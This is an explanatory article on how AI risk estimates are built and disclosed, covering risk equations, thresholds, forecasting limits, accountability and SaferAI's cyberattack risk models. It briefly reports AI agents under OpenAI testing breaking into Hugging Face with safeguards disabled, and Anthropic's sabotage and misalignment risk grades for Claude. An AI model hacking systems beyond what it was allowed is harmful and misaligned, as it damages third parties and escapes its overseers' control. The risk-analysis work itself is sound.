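# Publishing the Assumptions, Models and Sensitivity Analyses Behind AI Risk Estimates

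## What an AI risk estimate is made of

An AI risk estimate gives the likelihood and size of a harm from an artificial intelligence system. Developers make these estimates when deciding whether to release a system, and researchers make them to inform regulators. Publishing the reasoning behind an estimate means releasing, along with the conclusion, the chains of events its makers considered, the values they used in the calculation, what their experts said, and how much the result changes when an assumption changes. Outsiders can then check the estimate from the published text or through external review, in which a body outside the developer often also sees unpublished evidence.

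Much of the vocabulary comes from older safety-critical industries. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international product-safety standard, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. A hazard is a source of risk, such as an AI system's ability to write malicious software. A scenario is one path from a hazard to a harm. A risk model is the set of scenarios, steps and quantities used to calculate a risk estimate. It is separate from the AI model whose risk is being estimated. Each quantity that needs a value, such as the number of attackers, is a parameter. The baseline is the risk that would exist without the AI system, and uplift is how much the system changes that risk.

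### Probabilities, yearly losses and verbal grades

Some estimates are probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) summarises an example by the researcher Luca Righetti. He supposed a test found that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. He then estimated how much more probable an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become. His estimate is a change in probability that applies only if AI has that effect.

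Another form is the expected yearly loss, which is the average of the possible damages in a year, weighted by their probabilities in a risk model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) calculated it in US dollars for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, but advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Developers more often describe risk in words than in numbers. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report (a document in which a developer argues what level of risk its systems pose) on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The company rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Banded scales fall between words and numbers. The UK's National Risk Register, for instance, plots categories of impact against categories of likelihood, so readers can at least compare a pandemic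 with a cyberattack.

### Estimates and thresholds

Most of the numbers that AI developers publish about dangerous abilities are test scores, not risk estimates. Developers compare these scores with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company has said it will add safety measures. One threshold might be the ability to give workable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Such a threshold doesn't include a probability or an amount of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, because the outcome also depends on how many malicious people want to use the system, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model and object to using them as its output.

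A risk threshold is a level of risk above which a developer or regulator says a system should not be built or deployed. It uses the same units as a risk estimate, so the two can be compared. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

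### The risk equation and an invented example

Murray and colleagues, in the methodology paper, calculate risk as a product of three terms:

risk = frequency of attempts × probability that the whole sequence succeeds × harm per success

An estimate of deliberate misuse can split the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each attacker makes per year. AI could draw in people who would not have tried before, and it could let existing attackers work faster. Experts can judge these two effects more accurately when they consider them separately.

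This example and its figures are invented. Criminal groups extort money from companies. To succeed, a group must enter a company's network, take control of its important systems, and then force the company to pay. Without AI, 20 groups each make 10 attempts a year. The table gives the remaining values, and the corresponding values if the groups have an AI system.

| Parameter | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
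|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Probability of entering the network | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Probability of then taking control | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Probability of then forcing payment | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Probability that all three steps succeed | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| Loss per success | $1m | $1.2m | 1.2 |
| Expected yearly loss | $10m | $38.9m | 3.9 |

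In the baseline, 200 attempts a year at a success probability of 0.05 yield 10 successes, which at $1m each cost $10m. With AI, 360 attempts at a probability of 0.09 yield 32.4 successes, which at $1.2m each cost about $38.9m. The loss almost quadruples because the increases multiply, even though no single parameter doubles.

Analysts can express the uplift as an absolute amount, here $28.9m a year, or as the ratio of the loss with AI to the baseline loss, here 3.9. Koessler and colleagues prefer the absolute form for comparison with a threshold, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A ratio shows how strongly the AI system affects a given crime, but nobody can convert it into an amount of harm without the baseline.

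### What lies beneath the number

The estimate depends on a series of choices made before the multiplication, starting with which scenarios to include. The $38.9m covers extortion by criminal groups and leaves out government spies, amateurs acting alone, and AI systems that cause damage without a human attacker.

The next part of the estimate was its structure, meaning the steps within the scenario and how they combine. The example treats all three steps as necessary, so it multiplies their probabilities. Each probability is conditional on the step before, so 0.4 is the chance that a group already inside the network takes control. If the groups instead had two independent methods of taking control, each sufficient on its own and with a 0.4 chance of working, the probability of taking control would be 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the baseline loss would be $16m. The parameter values are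 the same in this version, and the loss differs because of a structural assumption, which is a choice about which scenarios, steps and dependencies the risk model contains.

Each parameter then needs a value supported by evidence. For the baseline, analysts can use incident reports and historical rates, although attackers publish little about their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. The values with AI are harder to estimate, because the evidence is indirect and doesn't measure quantities such as how many criminal groups there will be next year. Murray and colleagues list the kinds of evidence that can inform these values: benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems; red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave; and uplift studies, which compare people doing a task with and without AI.

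Where data are lacking, risk estimates draw on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts. An elicitor might ask a security specialist how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain piece of malware if it has full access to an AI system that can solve a certain coding task but nothing harder. The specialist gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

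The last layer is aggregation, which turns many uncertain answers into one result. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each parameter from the range an expert considered plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The output is a spread of possible losses, and the "expected" loss is its average. That average can be a poor guide to the typical case. When Murray and colleagues used human experts' answers to simulate ransomware attacks on smaller firms, a few very large losses pulled the average above the middle half of the results.

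In a sensitivity analysis, an analyst changes a parameter or part of the model's structure and runs the calculation again. This can reveal load-bearing assumptions, the ones that, if wrong, would change the conclusion.

A reader who sees only "$38.9m" can recover almost none of this, because very different risk models give the same figure. In one, also invented, two groups each make a single attempt a year on an electricity grid, with a success probability of 0.01944 and a loss of $1bn per success. In another invented model, 324 groups each attempt 120 small frauds a year, a tenth of which succeed at $10,000 apiece. Under the first model, most years pass without any loss and an attack succeeds about once in 26 years, while under the second there are nearly 4,000 victims every year. The two risks need quite different defences, and an expert on electricity grids would have nothing useful to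 say about the second.

A figure alone also doesn't show what it covers. US regulators once limited the risk from each of three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast) to 30 in a million, and later replaced the three limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all of them together. As Koessler and colleagues point out, the overall level hardly changed. Someone who compared the two limits without knowing what each covered would have concluded that the rules had become three times laxer. Anyone publishing an AI risk estimate likewise needs to state the period, places and kinds of harm it covers, and whether it includes indirect effects.

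### The proposal to set risk thresholds

If AI risk estimates were reliable, a regulator could set an acceptable level of risk and hold developers to it. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI consider this the ideal, but for now they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a system. A risk model connects the two kinds of threshold by letting the developer work backwards from an unacceptable level of harm to the capabilities that would produce it.

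There are three reasons to set risk thresholds first. They concern the harm that society bears. They let a company hold biological and cyber risks to the same standard, whereas separately chosen capability thresholds may tolerate far more risk in one field than in the other. And setting a limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide, once it has a product to sell, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

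Koessler and colleagues also set out the objections to risk thresholds. A general-purpose technology has many effects, and somebody must decide which ones a developer answers for. Thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates. The acceptable level of risk is a moral question, and existing regulators differ widely on it. Their limits on the probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. But they call the lack of reliable risk estimates "the main limitation" of thresholds, and give several causes. There are few past incidents, so estimates rest on modelling and expert judgement. Rare, very large events are difficult to estimate in any industry. Researchers have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their systems can do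 and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence about who might attack and what is vulnerable.

In the invented example, suppose a regulator allows an AI system to add at most $20m to the expected yearly loss. With an uplift of $28.9m, the system fails. The developer then introduces safeguards that deter the ten new groups, which cuts the total expected loss to $25.9m and the uplift to $15.9m, so the system passes. But if the true probability of a successful attack is 0.11 instead of 0.09, the uplift is $21.7m and the system fails again. No expert can claim to know such a probability to within two percentage points, which is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them until estimates improve.

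Practice in 2026 has moved only part of the way towards the proposal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., April 2026) found that developers of the most capable systems still mostly define acceptable risk through capability thresholds. Many also consider added risk, but they measure it from different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's. A baseline that moves with each release can hide the cumulative increase in risk. If each of five successive systems raises the risk by 20%, every step looks modest, but the total ends up about two and a half times as high as at the start.

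Explicit limits on risk itself are still weak or missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded developers' safety policies, gave one company 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The company had promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word. It also had no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the danger that an AI system acts on goals its developers did not intend. Developers also still express important conclusions as verbal grades. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Readers can't tell from those words alone whether the estimated risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

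## Why outcomes cannot check the number

If Anthropic had published probabilities in place of "very low" and "low", readers would have known how far its estimate had risen, but they still could not have checked either probability against events. If a weather forecaster often gives a 30% chance of rain, a year of records is enough to show whether it rained on about 30% of those days. A developer that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per year could wait a lifetime without learning whether 1 in 100 would have been closer. When events can't test an estimate in time, outsiders can only examine how its makers reached it, and the argument for publishing the reasoning starts there.

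### Ten quiet years

Suppose one analyst puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, another puts it at 1 in 100, and ten years pass without one. If the risk is constant and the years are independent, the probability of this outcome is 0.9999¹⁰, or 0.999, under the first analyst's estimate and 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, under the second's. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore favour the first estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 (0.999 divided by 0.904). A reader who initially found the two estimates equally credible should now favour the first by 52.5% to 47.5%. The ratio would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to reach 20.

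Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes much longer, about 30,000 years without the event. If the yearly risk were 1 in 10,000, the chance of going that long without the event would be about 5% (0.9999ⁿ = 0.05 when n is about 30,000). By the same reasoning, ten years without the event rule out only yearly risks above about 26%.

Other industries also set limits that are hard to confirm. Directly demonstrating that an aircraft meets the US limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would take about three billion failure-free hours. Airlines fly many similar aircraft at once, so the hours add up quickly, but a whole society adds only one year of exposure to a catastrophe each calendar year.

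A catastrophe within the ten years would be much stronger evidence. Its probability is 0.001 under the first analyst's figure and 0.096 under the second's, so it would favour the second analyst by about 96 to 1. The first analyst could still attribute the catastrophe to bad luck, and the evidence would come only from the event that the estimate was meant to help prevent.

This argument applies only to rare harms. The hypothetical frauds had nearly 4,000 victims a year, so a badly wrong estimate would become obvious within months if the victims reported them. The hypothetical attacks on electricity grids had the same expected yearly loss, but even if the risk model is exactly right, there is about a two in three chance that no attack succeeds in a decade.

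Near misses are hard to add to the record. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, found them poorly documented, and people disagree about how to count them. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An essay in Breakthrough Journal that year pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately disabled the safeguards it uses in commercial products, and argued against extrapolating from such episodes to catastrophe. Anthropic, by contrast, cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its grade for misalignment risk. Counting a break-in as evidence about catastrophe requires a risk model that connects the two.

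### Track records on other questions

A forecaster who has done well on elections and wars may deserve trust about AI. Forecasting tournaments measure accuracy with scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

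Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued 2026) that neither rule can catch a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them all. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million.

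F is the better forecaster, but F and G differ only on the 1% of questions with true probabilities below 1%, and G scores only slightly worse on those. If the lowest probability G ever gives is ε, F's average advantage over all questions is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. Luck makes both forecasters' scores vary by far more than that, so the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. When ε is 0.01, that is about a hundred million and a trillion forecasts, respectively.

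These figures depend heavily on F and G answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and a rough calculation with the other assumptions unchanged gives about 100,000 forecasts under either rule. Narayanan and Kapoor call the exaggeration "empirically undetectable", which is therefore too strong in principle but true in practice, since a large tournament may ask fewer than 150 questions in a year.

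A developer has an incentive to understate its risk. Suppose the true yearly risk is 1 in 100 and a company reports one in a million. Under the logarithmic score, the company does slightly better in every year without a catastrophe than a rival that faces the same risk and reports it honestly. The company is penalized for its understatement only if the catastrophe happens.

Even a perfect record of forecasting elections would not show that someone can forecast AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We would not believe it, because skill at one kind of question need not carry over to a very different kind. Researchers have tried to avoid the long wait for outcomes with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. It worked about as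 well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. But it gives forecasters of AI catastrophe no new evidence, and they could score well by staying close to published figures.

### Systems change before a record accumulates

The calculation for ten quiet years assumed a constant risk, which makes outcomes look more informative than they are. If a developer replaces its AI system every six months, each system provides only half a year of evidence. Half a quiet year favours the analyst who said 1 in 10,000 by a ratio of 1.005.

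Adding the half-years together doesn't solve the problem, because later systems may be more dangerous. If a yearly risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles every year, the chance of ten quiet years is about 0.90, almost the same as under a steady yearly risk of 1 in 100. We therefore couldn't tell from a quiet decade which of the two risks we faced. Yet the doubling risk passes 5% by the tenth year and reaches about 10% in the eleventh.

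The world around the system also changes. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models describe one likely attack against an assumed level of defence, while attackers and defenders both change their methods from month to month. A high estimate can also lead a company to add safeguards. If no disaster follows, the estimate may still have been correct for the system without them. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasted AI with asteroids. An astronomer can estimate the risk of an impact by assuming that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, but AI has no such natural starting point, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

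### Accountability for outcomes and for process

Holding someone to account involves more than reading what they have published. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

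Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential to accountability, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as damage to a reputation, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still obtain redress. Transparency alone is not accountability, because a document can be open to everyone without any particular body examining it. A developer that publishes a risk report has supplied an explanation, but accountability also requires someone who can question the developer and possible consequences if the answers are poor. A critical verdict from an outside evaluator such as METR has consequences for the developer only if customers, investors or governments act on it.

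Bovens also describes accountability as retrospective, so a forum can judge a developer's past decisions even before any harm happens. The developer has already chosen its scenarios, accepted some evidence and rejected the rest, and released the system.

People can be held accountable for their results (outcome accountability) or for how they worked (process accountability). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, observe that most real arrangements mix the two. A surgeon, for example, may have to answer both for a patient's death and for whether the operation followed accepted practice. For AI catastrophe, there is no outcome to judge, which leaves only process accountability.

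### Experiments on the two kinds of accountability

For a long time psychologists thought it was better to lose accountability for outcomes than accountability for process. Later researchers cite a 1996 experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, in which people judged the attitudes of others, as evidence that answering for results makes people think in less complex ways. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without telling the batter how to do it.

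Later studies suggested that the advantage of process accountability was narrower. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reported three studies in which people made judgements from several cues. Process accountability consistently improved judgement in simple tasks, where people could weigh each cue separately, but this advantage did not extend to complex tasks, where they had to consider the cues in combination. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) found no benefit.

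The experiment closest to risk estimation took place in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored in 2014 and 2015. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,850 people who forecast world events over ten months. The tournament had 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a certain date. Earlier experiments had mostly lasted a single session and used tasks whose answers the experimenters knew.

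The researchers trained the forecasters for 90 minutes, then randomly assigned them to groups judged by different rules. One group was judged only on accuracy and saw its Brier scores as questions resolved, about three times a month. Another was judged only on process. Half of its score measured habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as making more forecasts per question and including more links in written justifications. The other half came from fellow forecasters, with about eleven rating the usefulness of each justification. A hybrid group was judged equally on accuracy and process.

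Chang and colleagues then averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, the outcome group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. Forecasters who weren't held accountable scored 0.41, but that comparison is weaker because the researchers had recruited them separately and hadn't trained them. Chang and colleagues had predicted that process accountability would hamper people in the long run, because those who must follow good practice stop experimenting. They can also defend a bad forecast by saying they followed the rules.

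The outcome group could learn from a steady supply of settled questions. Nobody estimating the risk of AI catastrophe will have one, so this result isn't a reason to prefer outcome accountability there. But it does suggest that process accountability is the weaker tool, and that its value depends on what reviewers reward. Developers will supply links and completed checklists if reviewers reward them.

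The experiments also measured whether accountability makes people's own estimates more accurate. Another purpose of publishing the reasoning is to let others find mistakes, and none of the experiments measured how well outsiders do that with estimates of rare events.

### The case against using the numbers at all

If people cannot check a probability against events, they can examine the reasoning behind it or stop using it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments stop using such probabilities to set policy on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction from AI. Their starting principle is that "probabilities carry no authority by themselves". A government that restricts people because of a forecast owes them an explanation, unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race. In their view, a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable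 people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would burden companies and users who benefit from open models.

They then consider how a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic. Insurers reason from past cases, but there are none similar to human extinction by AI. Astronomers can combine past cases with theory. They can extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin global agriculture. No comparable theory describes technological progress or how governments will respond to it. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously.

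Narayanan and Kapoor take their evidence from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and forecasters with strong track records spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the written rationales, they found speculation that anyone might offer and no quantitative models of what would happen after powerful AI arrived.

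Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should ignore these probabilities and choose policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. They would also reject restrictions on AI development. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and policies should also do good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to limit other people's freedom bears the burden of proof. But a developer that releases a system because it judges the risk "very low" also imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it, so by the same principle it owes them reasons too.

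Narayanan and Kapoor object less to published reasoning than their essay's title suggests. They want forecasts to come with a clear account of the method and evidence, and they praise the persuasion tournament for providing one. Their harshest criticism is of surveys that publish only the combined answers of many researchers. Their objection also applies only to estimates of extinction risk. A risk model of ransomware can start from past attacks, even if analysts have to guess how AI will change them.

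Explicit numbers can also be useful even if they are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor could show how much the tournament's participants disagreed only because the participants had to write down percentages. If everyone had answered "low but not negligible", no one could have seen the disagreement. Jackson and colleagues add that a quantitative risk model can show where experts disagree. Two analysts whose totals differ tenfold may find that they agree on the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and disagree only on how often attacks succeed. They then know which evidence to look for. This doesn't always help, since a follow-up to the persuasion tournament traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

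Nuclear power offers a precedent. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system by breaking the failure down into smaller events. Critics attacked the study's probabilities, and in 1979 the Commission withdrew part of its support. But the study had also found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the danger than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island later that year resulted from such faults. Readers who distrusted the probabilities could still have learned from the study's analysis of how accidents happen.

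### Testing parts of a risk model

An insurer can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues accept that AI risk models have no such record, and propose testing the models' components instead. Some quantities in a risk model concern events that happen often or that researchers can safely cause.

Their main example is uplift studies, such as randomised trials with novice hackers. In the invented extortion example, AI raised the probability of entering a company's network from 0.5 to 0.6. A trial with nearly 400 people using AI and as many working without it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Such a trial would be expensive but feasible, unlike waiting 30,000 years. Jackson and colleagues would compare the trial's results with the risk model's estimate before feeding those results into the model. If the analysts published their estimate first,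 outsiders could see whether it was right.

Analysts can test other parameters by running a risk model on past years and comparing its output with what happened, although sources often disagree widely about the damage from the same attacks. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI was involved. As attackers adopt AI for routine work, researchers will find it harder to observe attacks made without it, and therefore to measure the baseline. Jackson and colleagues expect that uplift studies with recruited participants may then be the only way to estimate what AI adds.

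Some assumptions can turn out to be wrong long before any catastrophe. An analyst may assume that 30 criminal groups will be active next year, or that a certain defence stops most attacks. The workshop participants wanted risk modellers to record each such assumption, the evidence for it and their confidence in it, and to revise the model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system. They also proposed sensitivity analysis as a partial substitute for outcomes, though it only shows where an error would matter.

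Even good results for every component would not validate the total, because the components may depend on one another. Suppose a trial places all its participants inside a company's network and measures how many take control of it. In a real attack, only the groups that managed to break in would reach that step, and they are likely to be the more skilled ones, so the trial would understate their chance of success. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues note that an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Most current risk models nevertheless treat their parameters as independent. Estimating the dependencies takes a lot of work, since a model with five parameters has ten pairs to consider and a model with ten has 45.

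Testing a component also cannot reveal a scenario that the analysts left out. Jackson and colleagues suggest that, because of such omissions, many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on the risk. An outsider needs to see the list of included scenarios to notice that one is missing.

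## Disclosing the causal model

An outsider needs more than a list of scenarios to rebuild the calculation. To reproduce the $38.9m in the invented extortion example, a reader would also need to know the three steps and their order, whether success at one step changes the chance of success at the next, what the analysts assumed about the world without AI, and what rule combines the values. To judge whether the estimate covers enough, the reader would need to know which scenarios the analysts rejected and why. Together these make up the causal model, the analysts' account of how a hazard turns into harm. Analysts usually draw it as a tree or a network.

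### Trees and networks

An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches wherever something can succeed or fail. In the extortion example, the initiating event is an attempted attack. Of the 200 attempts in the baseline year, 100 fail to enter the network, 60 get in but fail to take control, 30 take control but get no money, and 10 end in payment. The tree shows that the $10m estimate covers only the ten companies that paid. It leaves out the cleanup costs of the 90 companies whose intrusions ended without a payment. With AI, the number of these intrusions rises to about 184.

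A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from the harm, which analysts call the top event, back to the causes that could produce it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes of which any one is enough. As Jackson and colleagues explain, analysts use fault trees to find the smallest combinations of failures that lead to the top event. If one of those combinations contains only one failure, that failure alone can cause the harm.

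In a Bayesian network, each uncertain quantity is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. An analyst can use the network to show that one cause, such as an AI system's skill at writing code, affects several steps of an attack, and can update the estimate when a new test result arrives. The drawback is that somebody must supply many probabilities. A step that depends on one yes-or-no cause needs two, but a step that depends on ten needs 1,024.

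### SaferAI's nine cyberattacks

Few published risk models explain how an AI system's hacking abilities might lead to harm, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI. One detailed attempt came in December 2025 from Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They built nine risk models in six steps: choosing scenarios, breaking each one into parameters, estimating the baseline, picking tests that indicate what an AI system can do, estimating how the parameters change as test results improve, and combining everything in a simulation.

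To choose scenarios, they sorted cyberattacks by attacker, target and method. They placed attackers on a five-level scale of operational capacity, from hobbyist hackers (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). They put targets into four groups. They then narrowed the combinations to nine scenarios by favouring those that had been common in the past, dropping unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and keeping only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

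| Attacker level | Attack | Estimated yearly loss with the AI of late 2025, against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Higher |
| OC2 | Data theft using purchased passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| OC3 | Flooding a company's servers with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
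| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure facility | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage with malware that keeps changing its form | Lower |

Readers need the selection rules to interpret the results. Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, so an increase in seven of the nine scenarios does not mean that AI worsens 78% of all cyberattacks. The scenarios also cover five of the 20 possible pairings of the five attacker levels with the four target groups, and none involves transport or the emergency services.

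The realism rule excluded hobbyists who attack critical infrastructure, because hobbyists generally can't do that today. But an AI system that made such attacks possible could matter more than one that made phishing slightly more effective. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles this case poorly. If nobody carries out a certain type of attack now, the baseline is zero, and analysts have to justify the number of future attackers without a known figure to adjust. Also publishing the rejected combinations, with the rule that eliminated each one, would help readers check how the analysts applied such rules.

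Each of the nine risk models has the same four factors as the extortion example: attackers, attempts, probability of success and damage. For the steps within an attack, Murray and colleagues used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. They considered mapping an attack on one typical computer network but decided against it because no single network could represent a whole class of victims, and data on specific networks are scarce. They included a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack, so an attacker must succeed at every tactic in the model, and the probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each tactic.

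Some tactics involve several techniques, which Murray and colleagues combined using three rules. AND means the attacker needs all of the techniques. OR means one is enough and the attacker can try them all. CHOICE means one is enough but the attacker has time to try only one. The extortionists had two independent methods of taking control, each with a 0.4 chance of working. The baseline used OR and gave a loss of $16m. The loss would be $10m under CHOICE and $4m under AND. A reader who had every probability but not the rule could be wrong about the loss by a factor of four.

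The baseline is also a choice. Murray and colleagues defined it as a world in which attackers either have no AI or have AI that cannot solve even the easiest test task in the study. They took most of the data from the preceding two to three years and argued that few attackers used AI then. But they report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, could solve 12.5% of the tasks in one of their two tests in May 2024. If some attackers were already getting help from such systems, the baseline includes part of the effect it should exclude, and the estimated uplift is too small.

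The two tests are Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks by difficulty and described an AI system by the hardest one it could solve. Each parameter has a different value for each level of difficulty. Nine human experts estimated these values for ransomware against small companies, and a language model simulating experts estimated them for the other eight scenarios. Murray and colleagues put the results into a Bayesian network with the test scores at its root, so a reader with the whole network can enter a newer system's scores and get a new estimate.

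Setting out the network this way also makes weak links easier to find. Neither test measures social engineering, or manipulating people, for instance with a convincing email. Murray and colleagues call this a limitation and assume that skill at the tested tasks gives some indication of skill at the untested ones. The phishing scenario depends most obviously on this assumption, and it also showed the largest increase with the AI of late 2025.

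### What the models found and what SaferAI released

When Murray and colleagues assumed an AI system that could solve every task in both tests, the estimated losses were considerably higher still than with the AI of late 2025. They found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps unskilled or skilled attackers more. They also paired small and large targets to see whether AI lets attackers move on to bigger victims. They saw no clear sign of this for ransomware, and the results for infrastructure were mixed. AI increased the number of attackers going after large facilities more than the number going after small ones, but it increased successful attacks on large facilities less.

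The two decreases are harder to interpret. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would slow down or mislead skilled attackers, but part of the decrease came from how the simulation combines estimates. For quantities such as damage per attack, it uses a distribution whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline damage ranges from $0.2m to $13.8m, with a most likely value of $1m and a mean of $3m. A simulated expert then raises the most likely damage to $1.2m because of AI, but gives a range of only $0.8m to $1.6m. The mean drops to $1.2m, so the estimated loss falls by 60% even though the typical attack is estimated to be worse. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the expected losses. A reader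 who saw only that the estimate was lower might conclude that AI makes spies less effective.

This is one reason to heed their warning against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They describe the results as illustrative and consider them more useful for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. A ratio can stay roughly right even when an error makes the dollar figures badly wrong. Giving the extortionists that second method of taking control raises the loss with AI from $38.9m to $58.3m, but its ratio to the baseline loss only moves from 3.9 to 3.6. Using ratios doesn't fix the problem with the ranges, though, because that error affected only the estimates with AI.

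SaferAI's report includes one full baseline model, for ransomware against small companies, along with the values adjusted for AI. It also summarizes all nine models and describes the imaginary experts that the language model played. Murray and colleagues promised to separately release the code and prompts for the simulated experts, the experts' written reasons for their estimates, and an interactive tool for exploring the results. They said only that the code would be released in "the near future".

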